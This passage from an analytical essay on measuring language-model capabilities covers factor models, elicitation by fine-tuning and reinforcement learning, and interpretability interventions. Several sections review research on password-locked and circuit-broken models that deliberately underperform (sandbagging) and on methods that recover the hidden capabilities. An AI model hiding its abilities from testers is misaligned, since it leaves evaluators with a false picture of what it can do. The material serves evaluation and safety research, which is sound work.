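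*Nature* published a later version of the study in 2026. Microsoft's summary of it, *ADeLe*, reports about 88% accuracy in predicting whether models such as GPT-4o will succeed on new tasks. In the 2025 version, GPT-4o answered 71% of the questions correctly, so always predicting success for that model would have been 71% accurate.

Zhou and colleagues say that their method gives "causal" explanations. If a model's abilities on four scales are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a task's demands are 0, 4, 1 and 0, they would predict failure and attribute it to the second ability. This is much more informative than an average score, but the evidence for the causal claim is incomplete. Their classifiers learned from the demand ratings and each model's record of successes, without using the 18 abilities. The classifiers' accuracy therefore shows that the ratings capture much of what makes questions hard, but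 not that the model has 18 corresponding properties. Some demands also tend to occur together. Ratings for abstraction, for example, correlated at more than 0.8 with those for two other demands, so a model that fails at questions requiring a lot of abstraction may be failing because of something else they require. To find out which demand is responsible, a tester would have to write questions that differ in one demand and match in the others.

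The profiles suggest that different kinds of training affect different abilities. Knowledge depended mostly on model size, while models trained to reason at length did better at logic, mathematics and, more surprisingly, questions about what other people think. The last result comes from only about 300 questions. If the general pattern is right, a single number such as the Epoch index can still rank models usefully, but two models with the same score may have quite different strengths.

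### Causal links between capabilities

In *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning*, Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues (2025) try to infer which capabilities cause which others from the scores of more than 1,500 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard's six benchmarks. They conclude that three latent capabilities form a chain, in which general problem solving affects instruction following, which affects mathematical reasoning.

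Correlations alone usually can't establish whether A causes B or B causes A, because both hypotheses may predict the same correlations. Jin and colleagues therefore group the models by the base model they were built on. This removes one confounder, since a good base model may improve everything built on it, and gives them several populations to compare. They assume that capabilities produce benchmark scores in the same way in every group, while the links between capabilities can vary in strength. Under this and other assumptions, including that the relationships are linear, the differences between groups provide evidence about the direction of the links.

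Controlling for the base model is a clear improvement on treating thousands of related models as independent, but two of the assumptions behind the conclusion are doubtful. First, a developer who trains a model on mathematics problems may also train it to follow instructions, so the same decision could affect both capabilities without either affecting the other. Second, the capabilities are named after the benchmarks they are most closely related to, and these names may be misleading. Many of the leaderboard's mathematics questions require an answer in a particular format, so the apparent effect of instruction following on mathematical reasoning could partly be an effect on formatting the answer correctly. An experiment could test this by training models to follow instructions about subjects other than mathematics, then scoring their mathematical answers with a checker that ignores format.

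### From a factor to a cause

A factor is a better candidate for a cause if its loadings are similar in model families left out of the original analysis and on questions written by different people. Task features measured beforehand should also predict how the factor relates to difficulty, as in ADeLe. These checks would show that the factor is not an artifact of shared model ancestry or test design, but they would not rule out Thomson's explanation, because many independent skills could produce equally stable loadings.

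Training experiments could help test whether a factor causes benchmark scores. If the factor with loadings of 0.9 for algebra, 0.8 for coding and 0.7 for translation causes those scores, a change that raises it by one standard deviation, and affects the scores only through it, should raise them by 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 standard deviations. Making the model larger would be a poor test because it would probably improve all three scores even if they depended on separate skills. A better test would raise the factor by the same amount in several ways, such as training one model on more text and giving another practice at reasoning. If one ability is responsible, each method should produce the same pattern of improvement across tasks, including tasks that were not used to find the factor. If there are many separate skills, the patterns should differ because each kind of training should improve a different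 set of skills.

Even a positive result would be about what training does to models, and the point about differences between individuals would still apply. To show that one thing inside a particular network contributes to success at algebra, coding and translation, researchers would have to find a candidate and alter it, as they do in experiments on a network's internal activations. Suppressing a shared cause should impair all three tasks, whereas if each task has its own circuit, researchers should be able to impair algebra and leave the other two almost unchanged.

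## Whether elicitation reveals a capability or adds one

To find out what a model can do, testers often train it a little further and test it again. The invented model's score rose from 31 to 70 after this training. But the training changes the model, so the second test no longer measures the model people asked about.

Harding and Sharadin count a fine-tuned model as a new model because they think tuning an existing model differs only in degree from training another that starts from its weights. But they think the new model's success can be indirect evidence about the old one. If a model learns to do a task well with very little compute compared with its original training, it could probably do the task already. They suggest that the compute required might even measure how hard a capability is to elicit.

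Their argument fits the behavior of models trained to refuse harmful requests. A little fine-tuning, even on harmless examples, can undo that training, and harmless examples can hardly have taught the model anything dangerous. When the examples are about the dangerous task, the inference that the model already had the capability is weaker. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) note that in such experiments it isn't always clear whether fine-tuning elicits a hidden capability or reintroduces it.

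### How cheap is cheap

Nearly all fine-tuning is small compared with a model's original training. Suppose the team has 300 worked examples of 1,000 tokens each, and the model goes through them ten times. That is 3 million tokens, less than a millionth of the original training if that used 10 trillion. Yet a few examples can supply exactly what a model lacks. If a model adds numbers without carrying, a handful of worked sums may be enough to correct it, but it would be odd to conclude that the model could carry all along.

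Comparing what the training examples contain with what the model gains is more informative. If training on algebra examples raises geometry scores as much as algebra scores, the examples probably didn't teach the model geometry.

The team could also give the same training to a model known to lack the capability. If this control model goes from 12 tasks to 65, the training can account for most of the original model's 70. If the control only reaches 20, the original model must have had something that the control lacked, though that might be only a head start, such as familiarity with the notation. Ryle's Richard Roe "can" swim in the sense that he is able to learn, and a model that learns quickly may have the capability only in that sense.

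A good control is hard to find because it should ideally differ from the original model only in the capability at issue. A much smaller model may lack that capability, but it will also lack many others, perhaps including the ability to follow the questions. A developer might come close by training a second model on data without the relevant material, but this would be expensive.

An example shows why the control matters. Suppose a small amount of training succeeds on 90% of the models that already have a capability. If it also succeeds on 30% of the models that lack it, a success triples the odds that the capability was already there, so someone who thought this was 50% likely should raise their estimate to 75%. If it succeeds on 85% of the models that lack it, they should raise their estimate only to 51%. Experiments on models with a known hidden capability can estimate the success rate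 on models that have the capability, but not the rate on models that lack it.

Another approach, proposed in *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), is to probe a model's capability using reinforcement learning with random rewards. Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to produce the answers that were rewarded. Random rewards can't teach the model which answers are right because they don't depend on correctness. If the model's score rises anyway, the improvement must come from something else, such as the model itself or the questions used in training. It could also come from the tester, because running the training 20 times and reporting the best result means using the answer key to choose that result.

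### Capabilities known in advance

Researchers can check an elicitation method on a model organism, a model deliberately trained to have a known property. In 2024, Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to do a task well when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to do it about as well as a much weaker model. They then tried to recover the good performance without using the password.

They say that a model has a capability if it does the task well under some "reasonable" prompt, one that doesn't effectively provide the capability. A prompt that asks the model to translate like a professional is reasonable, but one that includes a French–English dictionary is not. The password contains no information about code or mathematics, so by this definition the locked models have the capabilities it unlocks.

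Fine-tuning usually recovered the hidden performance, often with very few demonstrations. On tasks with long answers, such as writing code or solving competition mathematics problems, a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of it. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general and specialist knowledge, recovery took a few hundred. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that long answers are more informative and harder to memorise. The correct letter out of four provides at most two bits of information, so a model can learn very little about what the tester wants from four multiple-choice demonstrations.

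Several results indicate that the demonstrations didn't supply the skill. Training on one branch of mathematics restored performance on the others. Training on code also helped with mathematics in a model locked on both, even when code and mathematics had different passwords. As a sanity check, the researchers trained the locked model on demonstrations from the weak model, which were no better than the answers the locked model already gave, and scores still rose slightly on two of the four main tasks.

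Poor demonstrations, however, limited how much performance the locked models recovered. Models given demonstrations from Llama 7B, an older and weaker model, outperformed it but often remained well below their own performance with the password, no matter how many demonstrations they received. A developer who elicits a new model's skills with an older model's answers could therefore underestimate the new one. The locked models also never fully recovered their ability to explain mistakes in code, probably because they couldn't imitate the reference explanations well.

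Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, which needs a way to recognise good answers but no demonstrations. It recovered most of the performance on code and on explaining mistakes. It did worse on mathematics, where the locked model's visible answers were so poor that training had few successes to reward. When the locked model gave random output, reinforcement learning recovered nothing, although the capability was still there.

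### Later experiments and a conflict between them

Felix Hofstätter and colleagues compared more methods in *The Elicitation Game* (2025). According to *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026), Hofstätter's team found that prompting and fine-tuning could both elicit hidden capabilities on multiple-choice questions, but only fine-tuning worked for writing code. Steering, which adds a fixed quantity to a network's internal activations, failed on both kinds of task, and the team recommended fine-tuning.

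Le and colleagues dispute the result about steering. Their method, grafting, compares a model's activations when it answers normally with its activations when it withholds answers. They find a direction in which the two differ, and then set the position along that direction to its normal value at a few layers. They tested it on eleven password-locked models with between 1.5 and 32 billion weights, using school science questions. They measured recovery as

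(score after elicitation − locked score) / (score with password − locked score).

If a model scores 90% with the password and 10% without it, a method that raises its score to 70% without the password has recovered three-quarters of the gap. Grafting recovered 94% to 101% of the gap in every model, and fine-tuning recovered 90% to 103%. Adding random noise to the weights, a method from earlier work, recovered at most 3%.

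Grafting needs examples of normal behaviour, and for these models Le and colleagues recorded the activations with the password present, but a tester who has the password doesn't need an elicitation method. Le and colleagues also show that recordings from harmless science questions can recover about 90% of the gap on questions about hazardous knowledge, which would help a tester who can get honest answers only on safe subjects. When they didn't use the password at all, recovery fell to about 28%.

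Fine-tuning did much worse in *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, November 2026), which used Mistral models that Hofstätter and colleagues had made. Attention heads are the parts of a network that move information between positions in the text. The researchers identified heads whose activity became less coordinated with that of related heads when a model withheld answers. They then switched off or adjusted those heads, without using the password. Some of the models had received a second round of training, called circuit breaking, meant to make the locked capability harder to recover. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

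| Method | Locked, base | Locked, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five worked examples in the prompt | 58 | 51 | 27 | 28 |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 28 | 18 | 58 | 29 |
| Fine-tuning a small set of added weights | 39 | 21 | 55 | 34 |
| Adjusting selected attention heads | 52 | 52 | 57 | 39 |
| Random noise in the weights | 16 | 16 | 0 | 0 |

On the locked models, putting five examples in the prompt worked much better than training on examples. A tester who had tried only fine-tuning would have seriously underestimated models known to have the capability. Oddly, full fine-tuning did better on the base model after the extra training than before it.

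The number of demonstrations may explain much of the disagreement about fine-tuning. Niyigaba and colleagues used only four in their main comparison, on models that had only been instructed to underperform. If they used four here too, that is far fewer than the few hundred Greenblatt and colleagues needed for multiple-choice questions. Results also vary widely between runs with so few demonstrations. Fine-tuning on four brought Qwen3-32B to an average of 64% on MMLU, with a standard deviation of 19 points across five runs. With 16, the average was 74% and the standard deviation 2 points. A single bad run with four demonstrations could therefore look like evidence that the model didn't know the answers.

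The results also depend on how the capability was made conditional. Le and colleagues made their own circuit-broken model and found that no method they tried, including fine-tuning, recovered more than 19% of the gap. The model still had the capability, since it did nearly as well as ever with the password. On a circuit-broken model released by Hofstätter and colleagues, grafting seemed to recover 89% of the gap when only the choice of answer counted. But much of the text the model then wrote was incoherent, which multiple-choice scores alone would not have shown. When Le and colleagues required coherent text, the figure fell to 35%.

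### Why planted capabilities may be easier to find

Researchers deliberately give a model organism a capability and then make it conditional, often on something as simple as a password. Greenblatt and colleagues give three reasons natural cases may be harder. A natural capability may depend on the context in a more complicated way. It may also be less prominent in the network than the capabilities in their models, which they had usually trained to be good at the task before locking them. And a natural model may never produce even a poor version of the right behaviour, which would leave reinforcement learning with nothing to reward.

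One experiment tested whether the order of training mattered, using small networks that applied sequences of simple functions to numbers. Some networks learned all the functions before being locked, while others learned them in the locked state from the start. The second group needed two to four times as much data to unlock, but still unlocked with few demonstrations. This is reassuring, though the networks had only 18 million weights and were much smaller than the models that worry safety testers.

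Grafting raises a similar doubt, because the direction that worked for one way of making a capability conditional was nearly useless for another, even in the same kind of model. Nobody knows whether a model that withheld its abilities for reasons of its own would have one simple direction. With a model organism, researchers know when to stop, because the score with the password shows how much there is to recover. With a natural model, a disappointing result could mean that the method failed or that there was nothing more to find.

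### Reinforcement learning and rare successes

A larger dispute concerns models that nobody has deliberately locked. Developers often use reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers to improve a base model, which has only learned to predict text, at mathematics or programming. The gains can be large, but researchers disagree about whether the model learns to solve new problems or becomes more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve.

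The usual training method gives some reason to expect the second. For each question, the model produces a group of answers, and each answer receives a reward r of 1 if it passes the check and 0 if it fails. The training signal for an answer is, roughly,

(r − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the rewards.

If one answer in eight is right, its signal is about 2.65 and each wrong answer's is about −0.38, so training makes the right answer more likely. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average, so every signal is zero and the question contributes nothing to training. A model that succeeds on 2% of attempts will produce at least one right answer in about 15% of its groups of eight. For a model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, the figure is 0.08%.

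Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with versions trained further with reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained versions did better with one attempt at each problem, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems than its trained version within 128 attempts.

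Suppose, for example, that the base model succeeds on 2% of its attempts at each of two problems. After training, it succeeds on 60% of its attempts at one problem and never solves the other. The table gives pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts, averaged over the two problems.

| Attempts at each problem | 1 | 10 | 35 | 100 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model (%) | 2 | 18 | 51 | 87 | 99 |
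| Trained model (%) | 30 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The trained model scores fifteen times as high with a single attempt. The base model overtakes it at the 35th attempt because the trained model never solves the second of the two problems, however many attempts it gets. This result depends on the trained model's success rate on that problem being exactly zero. If it succeeded on even 1% of its attempts there, its average at 256 attempts would be about 96%, and the base model would be only slightly ahead.

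Yue and colleagues treat the base model's results as a limit on what the trained model can do. On AIME, a math competition, the base model could solve nearly every problem that its trained version solved. They also found that the range of problems the model could solve shrank during training. In one run, single-attempt accuracy on the training questions rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of questions solved within 256 attempts fell.

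To check whether the base models were guessing, the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to school mathematics problems that a model rarely got right. The base model had solved 25 such problems, and for 24 of them it had produced at least one valid line of reasoning. On AIME, it had done so for five of six solved problems, excluding one unclear case. Guessing is also an unlikely explanation for the programming results, since a program has to pass a set of tests.

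Their other evidence is less convincing. They measured how well the base model predicts the trained model's solutions, using perplexity:

exp(−(1/T) Σ log P(token)),

where T is the number of tokens in the solution, and P is the probability the base model gives to each token after the ones before it. The trained model's solutions had low perplexity, similar to that of the base model's more typical answers. Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model could already have produced them. But perplexity is an average per token. A solution of 1,000 tokens with a perplexity of 1.2 has a probability of about 1 in 10^79. This is also true of most long texts that a model does produce, so it doesn't refute them, but it means that low perplexity can't show that a particular solution would ever turn up. The comparison also used only two problems.

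By contrast, a model trained on a stronger model's solutions, a method known as distillation, did better than its base model at every number of attempts. Yue and colleagues conclude that distillation can introduce new patterns of reasoning, whereas current reinforcement learning mostly makes better use of patterns the base model already has.

### Longer training, hints and missing combinations

Critics replied that the training had been too short, an argument made in a 2025 project called ProRL. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) accept, in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, that longer, carefully controlled training can extend what a model can solve. *Ring-Zero* (2026), which describes the training of a model with a trillion weights, reports that the share of problems solved within 1,024 attempts rose early in training and then levelled off, while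 accuracy with a single attempt kept rising.

*Ring-Zero* describes the early phase as unlocking dormant abilities, but the scores would have looked the same if training had created new ones. The scores are still evidence against the claim that reinforcement learning never raises the number of problems a model can solve in a large but practical number of attempts.

Short training on easy problems fits the claim better. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small model solved after training but not before, when it always chose the most probable token. With 64 sampled attempts at each problem, the untrained model solved all 29, with an average success rate of 23.5% per attempt. The paper concludes that short training mainly stabilises what the model can already do, but longer training can add modest improvements in reasoning.

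Cai and colleagues tried to help models with problems they had almost no chance of solving. They gave each model 256 attempts at every problem to find the limits of what it could do. Then they trained it on a few worked solutions to problems near or just beyond those limits, and continued with reinforcement learning. They did this three times, with 20 problems each time. Across five models, the share of test problems solved within 256 attempts rose by 9.8 percentage points on average. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points.

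The improvement is evidence that a little teaching can produce gains that rewards alone did not. But a problem counted as "beyond the limit" if the model hadn't solved it within 256 attempts. A model that solves a problem on average once in every 1,000 attempts has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row. Some of the newly solved problems may therefore be ones the model could already solve, but too rarely to succeed in 256 attempts.

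Sixty worked solutions is very little training. The models' success after so little training suggests that they already had the capability if we use the test that Harding and Sharadin propose, but shows that they gained one if we use the test from Yue and colleagues. The same number of demonstrations could therefore count as elicitation in a study of locked models and as teaching in a study of reasoning. People who use different tests can agree on every score and still disagree about whether training revealed a capability or added one, so anyone who claims that it revealed one needs to specify which test they used.

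Some of the disagreement may come from differences in what the base model can already do. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, trained three small language models on artificial tasks that require combining simple operations. A model could perform every operation reliably and still never produce a complete solution, and in that case reinforcement learning failed to improve it. After a modest amount of training on combinations, complete solutions began to appear, and reinforcement learning produced large gains. Qu argues that there is no general answer to whether reinforcement learning adds or amplifies capabilities, because it depends on the state of the base model.

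This seems right, and it also explains why having the parts of a skill isn't enough for having the skill. Qu's models show that a model can perform each operation and still fail to perform two in a row, even though we would probably expect it to succeed.

### Getting the trained model's results from the base model

If a trained model mostly uses what the base model already has, the base model should be able to produce similar results without training. To get such results, Karan and Du (2025) proposed raising the probability of each complete answer to a power, such as four, and rescaling so that the probabilities sum to 100%. If the base model gives one answer a probability of 60% and another 40%, the first then has a probability of about 84%. They reported results close to those of reinforcement learning on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

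*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether making a base model's most likely answers even more likely reproduces the effect of reinforcement learning, with a limit of 8,192 tokens per answer. On MATH-500, this method raised the accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Base from 71.1% to 73.5%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 84.4%. In eight runs, the base model solved 400 of the 500 problems at least once with the method and 408 with ordinary sampling. On 120 harder problems from AIME, the method brought no consistent improvement. It evidently doesn't reproduce the effect of training, at least under that token limit.

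A mixture of the two models worked much better. The base model wrote most of each answer, but the mixture used the trained model's choice wherever the two models favoured different next tokens, which happened at about 4% of positions. Accuracy on the AIME problems rose from 10.0% to 18.4%, compared with 19.3% for the trained model, so the mixture recovered about 90% of the gain. Just making the base model begin each answer with "Alright", as the trained model does, raised its accuracy to 13.2%.

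The result with "Alright" is good evidence that some of the gain was easy to elicit, because one word contains no mathematics. The case that the remaining gain was elicited too is weaker. The trained model chose only about 4% of the tokens, but the mixture's answers were about 6,200 tokens long, so it made roughly 250 choices in each. A chess master who chose one move in 25 for a weaker player could win a lot of games, and we wouldn't credit the weaker player with knowing those moves. When Zhang and colleagues used the base model's most probable token where the two models differed, accuracy reached only 14.7%, so the trained model's choices supplied something that the base model didn't reliably provide.

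Those choices can affect everything that follows. The mixture's answers were nearly twice as long as the base model's, because a few changes were enough to redirect the base model, which could then continue competently on its own. Perhaps the base model has most of the skills needed for a solution but is bad at deciding when to use them. If so, whether we should say that training revealed a capability or added one depends on the task, because deciding what to do next is a large part of being able to solve a hard problem.

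### What the three views make of the results

On the view that a capability is what a model would do if it tried, the base model in the two-problem example probably can't solve either problem, because a 2% success rate isn't reliable enough. The trained model can solve one of them. This conclusion would change if the base model had rarely been trying. Yue and colleagues observed that base models often produce badly formatted or nonsensical text when the prompt contains no examples. If only 3% of the outputs were attempts and two-thirds of those succeeded, the success rate would also be 2%, but the model would look quite capable.

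On the same view, password-locked models are capable of the task. Their failures without the password count, because they attempt the task and do it badly. But they succeed reliably with the password, and reliable success under one set of conditions is enough for a model to have the capability. Fine-tuning can confirm that they have it, but doesn't count as one of the test conditions, because it changes the model.

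The descriptive view has less trouble with fine-tuning. A protocol can include training as well as a prompt, so "solves 70 tasks after training on these examples" is a valid description of the original model. Someone worried about stolen weights would also want this information, since a thief could train the model too. The base model does worse than the trained model with one attempt and better with 256, and a summary of its performance can report both results without contradiction. Supporters of this view may therefore see no need to ask whether training revealed a capability or added one. They would still need to know how the result depends on the examples before they could predict what different training would achieve.

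Realists have to say whether elicitation reveals a capability or adds one. They can say that password-locking masks a capability whose basis is still in the weights, and that this is why we would expect such small amounts of fine-tuning to succeed. They can explain rare successes more easily than Harding and Sharadin can, because dispositions come in degrees. On the realist view, the base model was weakly disposed to solve both problems, and training strengthened one disposition and weakened or removed the other. In Qu's experiment, a realist would say that the models had a basis for each operation but not yet for combining them, and that the extra training built it.

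These descriptions are plausible, but the scores don't establish them. If a locked model recovers after one demonstration, it is probably using its original mechanism for writing code, since one demonstration could hardly have created a new one. We can't assume the same after thousands of steps of reinforcement learning. The trained model may solve a problem with the same parts of the network that produced the base model's occasional successes, or with parts that training has reorganised, and its answers could look the same either way.

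## What interventions inside a model can show

Researchers have to look inside a network to find out whether training built a new mechanism or reused an old one. As the network processes text, each layer computes lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can record these numbers to see what information they contain, or change them to see how the output changes.

### Reading information and changing it

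A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict a property from a model's activations, such as whether a word is singular or plural. If it succeeds on new examples, the activations contain the information, but the model may not use it. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, compare this to throwing block letters that spell a word into a pond. With the right equipment, someone might work out the word from the ripples, but the pond doesn't represent the word. On the philosophical theories Millière and Buckner describe, activations represent a feature only if they carry information about it, influence behaviour in a way that matters for the task, and can be wrong about it. An ordinary probe gives evidence only for the first condition.

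A model can contain information long before that information affects its answers. Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, studied six sizes of Pythia, a family of open models, using copies saved at eight stages of training. After only 1,000 training steps, a probe could almost perfectly read the property each task depended on, at every size. The largest model's answers, however, started close to chance and became good only at the end of training. Xun also pushed the activations along the direction the probe had found. In 43 of the 48 combinations of size and stage, this had no more effect on the answers than pushing them in random directions. In four it made the answers worse, and in one it improved them.

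This is a good reason not to infer a capability from a probe. The models may still have used the information, because the direction from which a probe most easily decodes it need not be the one that later layers use. Xun deliberately used the simplest kind of push, along one direction in one place. The study's preregistered tests of how the timing depends on model size and training were also inconclusive.

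### Patching and steering

Suppose a model adds two-digit numbers, and researchers suspect that one component records whether to carry a one from the units column. They run the model on 27 + 35, which requires a carry, and save that component's activations. Then they run it on 51 + 23, which doesn't, and replace the component's activations with the saved ones, a technique called activation patching. The model would normally answer 74, and its new answer is a clue to what the saved activations contained.

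| Answer to 51 + 23 after patching | What the saved activations probably contained |
|---|---|
| 74 | Nothing that affects this sum |
| 84 | A signal to carry a one |
| 64 | The tens digit of the first answer |
| 62 | The whole of the first answer |

The usual textbook example is harder to interpret. In Millière and Buckner's version, researchers save activations while a model completes "The capital of France is" and patch them into a run on "The capital of Germany is". If the model now answers "Paris", the patched component helps to produce the answer. But the component may have contained either "France" or "Paris", and if it contained "Paris", the patch simply supplied the answer. Patching the same activations into a question about the language of Germany could help to distinguish these cases, because "French" would suggest that the component contained the country and "Paris" that it contained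 the answer.

Steering means adding a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to a model's activations. To make one for carrying, the researchers could average the activations over many sums that require a carry, do the same for sums that don't, and take the difference. Adding this vector should make the model carry when no carry is needed, and subtracting it should stop the model from carrying. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) reports that adding or subtracting a vector made models trained to reason at length backtrack (abandon one line of reasoning for another) more often or less often.

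Adding the same vector at every step is equivalent to changing a constant inside the network. If we identify a model by its architecture and weights, as Harding and Sharadin do, a steered model is strictly speaking a new model, just as a fine-tuned one is. So we can also ask whether steering reveals a capability or adds one. But a vector of a few thousand numbers has much less room for a new skill than billions of weights.

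### The same behaviour from different structures

Philosophers argued about hidden structure long before language models existed. Chomsky held that people can speak because they tacitly know rules that they can't state. In 1970, W. V. Quine objected that many sets of rules may fit everything a speaker says, and asked how we could tell which set guides the speaker.

Gareth Evans imagined a language of ten names and ten predicates, which make a hundred sentences. One speaker might have learned each sentence separately and another might have learned the twenty words, yet both would understand the same sentences. If the second speaker forgot a name, they would no longer understand any of the ten sentences containing it, whereas the first could forget just one sentence.

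Martin Davies developed this idea into an account of tacit knowledge. On his account, tacit knowledge requires a "causal common factor", a single component that helps to produce all the responses that follow a pattern. Such a factor would distinguish a model that calculates the sums of two-digit numbers from one that has memorised all 8,100 of them. If researchers disabled the component that the calculating model uses to carry from the units column, it should get wrong the 3,645 sums whose units add up to ten or more. Deleting one entry from the memorising model's list would make it get one sum wrong.

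Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues that language models can have tacit knowledge in Davies's sense. Davies required that inputs and outputs have meanings, that a common factor connect those related in meaning, and that the related inputs share some property that engages this factor. He thought neural networks couldn't meet the last condition because they represent a word slightly differently in each context. "Coffee", for example, has no single pattern common to "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee". Budding replies that related inputs need only have similar representations, as they do in language models.

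Budding's main evidence is a 2022 experiment by Meng and colleagues. They located the part of a model that seemed most important for recalling a fact, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, and edited its weights to change the fact. After an edit that moved the tower to Berlin, the model wrote that people walking to the tower pass the Brandenburg Gate. Edits usually carried over to paraphrases and left most other facts unchanged. We would expect this if a common factor were responsible, but not if the model had memorised each sentence separately.

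The evidence for the factor's location is weaker. Hase and colleagues later found that editing other parts of the network worked about as well, so a successful edit shows that a component can control an answer, but not that the model normally stores the fact there. Budding accepts that the evidence is preliminary and that a model may spread a fact over several layers. The looser condition on inputs also depends on these editing results, because the network may process similar representations differently.

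Even if further experiments confirmed these findings, each would concern a single fact. To show that one property explains a model's success on many tasks, researchers would need to find a factor common to those tasks, rather than a separate factor for each fact. No intervention would show that a capability is a cause in addition to the weights, because researchers can't change the capability without changing the weights or activations.

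### Capabilities that ordinary prompts don't reveal

In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) did much to develop the idea that a model can acquire a capability during training before ordinary prompts reveal it. They trained small image generators to draw large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles, using prompts made of numbers that specified colour and size. They then tested whether the models could draw small blue circles, which were not in the training data. They defined a model as having the capability if at least one method of prompting could get it to produce such new combinations.

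Researchers tested copies of an image-generating model saved during five training runs. With ordinary prompts, models from some runs drew small blue circles almost perfectly after about 8,000 steps, while models from other runs never did. When the researchers strengthened the part of the internal representation that stood for blue, models from all five runs succeeded from about 6,000 steps. Exaggerating the colour in the prompt, for example by changing the amounts of red, green and blue from (0.4, 0.4, 0.6) to (0.3, 0.3, 0.7), worked from about the same point.

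In runs that eventually responded to ordinary prompts, Park and colleagues also took the part of the final model that processes prompts and put it into earlier copies. This too worked from about 6,000 training steps. They conclude that the models first learned to vary colour and size independently, and only later to connect ordinary prompts to that ability.

Two results suggest that adding "blue" to a network that is supposed to draw something blue didn't simply give away the answer. The same change failed in copies from before the transition, which served as models without the capability. The later copies also had to combine the extra blue with a small circle, a combination that no training picture showed. I find this evidence convincing for these simple models. An exaggerated prompt also revealed the capability, so it wasn't hidden from every input.

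The paper extends the result with two experiments. In the first, the researchers hid the colour in half of the training prompts for red triangles and tested whether the models could draw blue ones. With exaggerated prompts, the models reached 100% accuracy after about 1,000 steps, but with ordinary prompts three of the five runs still failed after 2,000. The second experiment used CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. Ordinary prompts never got the model to draw women wearing hats reliably, even after 2 million steps, but internal changes did, with accuracy rising at around 500,000 steps.

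Park and colleagues suggest that generative models in general may acquire hidden capabilities suddenly. Their evidence comes from image generators, mostly trained on artificial pictures, and they assume that each concept corresponds to a direction in the network. Studies of language models have more often asked the related question of whether fine-tuning creates new mechanisms or uses existing ones.

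### Whether fine-tuning builds new mechanisms

Two early studies found that fine-tuning mostly reuses mechanisms a model already has. In 2023, Jain and colleagues fine-tuned small models on artificial tasks, including some models whose mechanisms they knew in advance. Fine-tuning usually left the original mechanism in place and added a "wrapper", a small change that affected whether the model used that mechanism. Capabilities that seemed to have disappeared came back after a little further training. In 2024, Prakash and colleagues studied how a language model keeps track of which object is in which box. Fine-tuning on mathematics made the model better at this, but it used largely the same circuit before and after.

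Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tried to reproduce the effect of reasoning training by steering a base model. They automatically sorted the sentences that a trained model wrote while reasoning into 5 to 15 kinds, and trained a steering vector in the corresponding base model for each kind. The base model then wrote the answers. Wherever the two models favoured different next tokens, the trained model's activations determined which vector to add.

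Venhoff and colleagues tested this combination on nine pairs of models and three sets of mathematics problems. For models trained with reinforcement learning, it recovered on average about 76% of the difference between the base and trained models, although it steered only about 5% to 12% of tokens. For models distilled from a stronger model's solutions, it recovered about 11%. They conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use mechanisms it already has, whereas distillation adds new ones.

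However, the trained model still helped to determine when to steer and in which direction in every answer, and the vectors were trained to make the base model predict the trained model's tokens. Venhoff and colleagues reply that so few vectors can't memorise the answers. This is a good reply, because a choice among 15 vectors carries less than 4 bits of information, apart from its timing and strength, whereas a choice from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can carry almost 17. The trained model therefore contributed less at each step than a model that replaces the base model's tokens with its own. But the decision about when to check a result, for example, still came from the trained model.

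The result for distilled models was poor, even though they scored about as well as models of similar size trained with reinforcement learning. Having a good model choose the vectors was evidently not enough. The distilled models may have reasoned in a style that a few fixed vectors couldn't reproduce, so the poor result doesn't prove that the base models lacked the mechanisms.

A representation can also exist before a model uses it for a particular purpose. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) describes a vector that was computed from a base model's activations and made the finetuned reasoning model backtrack. It worked about as well as a vector computed from the reasoning model itself, but neither vector made the base model backtrack. Finetuning evidently connected an existing direction to backtracking. The paper suggests that the direction may represent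 something more abstract that the two models use differently.

Some interventions inside a model have simple effects. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train steering vectors in base models, and these accounted for much of the improvement from full fine-tuning. The vector in the last layer mostly made the model begin its answer with words such as "To" or "Step". This is similar to making a base model start with "Alright", so any improvement in score from this vector probably comes from abilities the base model already had.

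### Controls for injected answers

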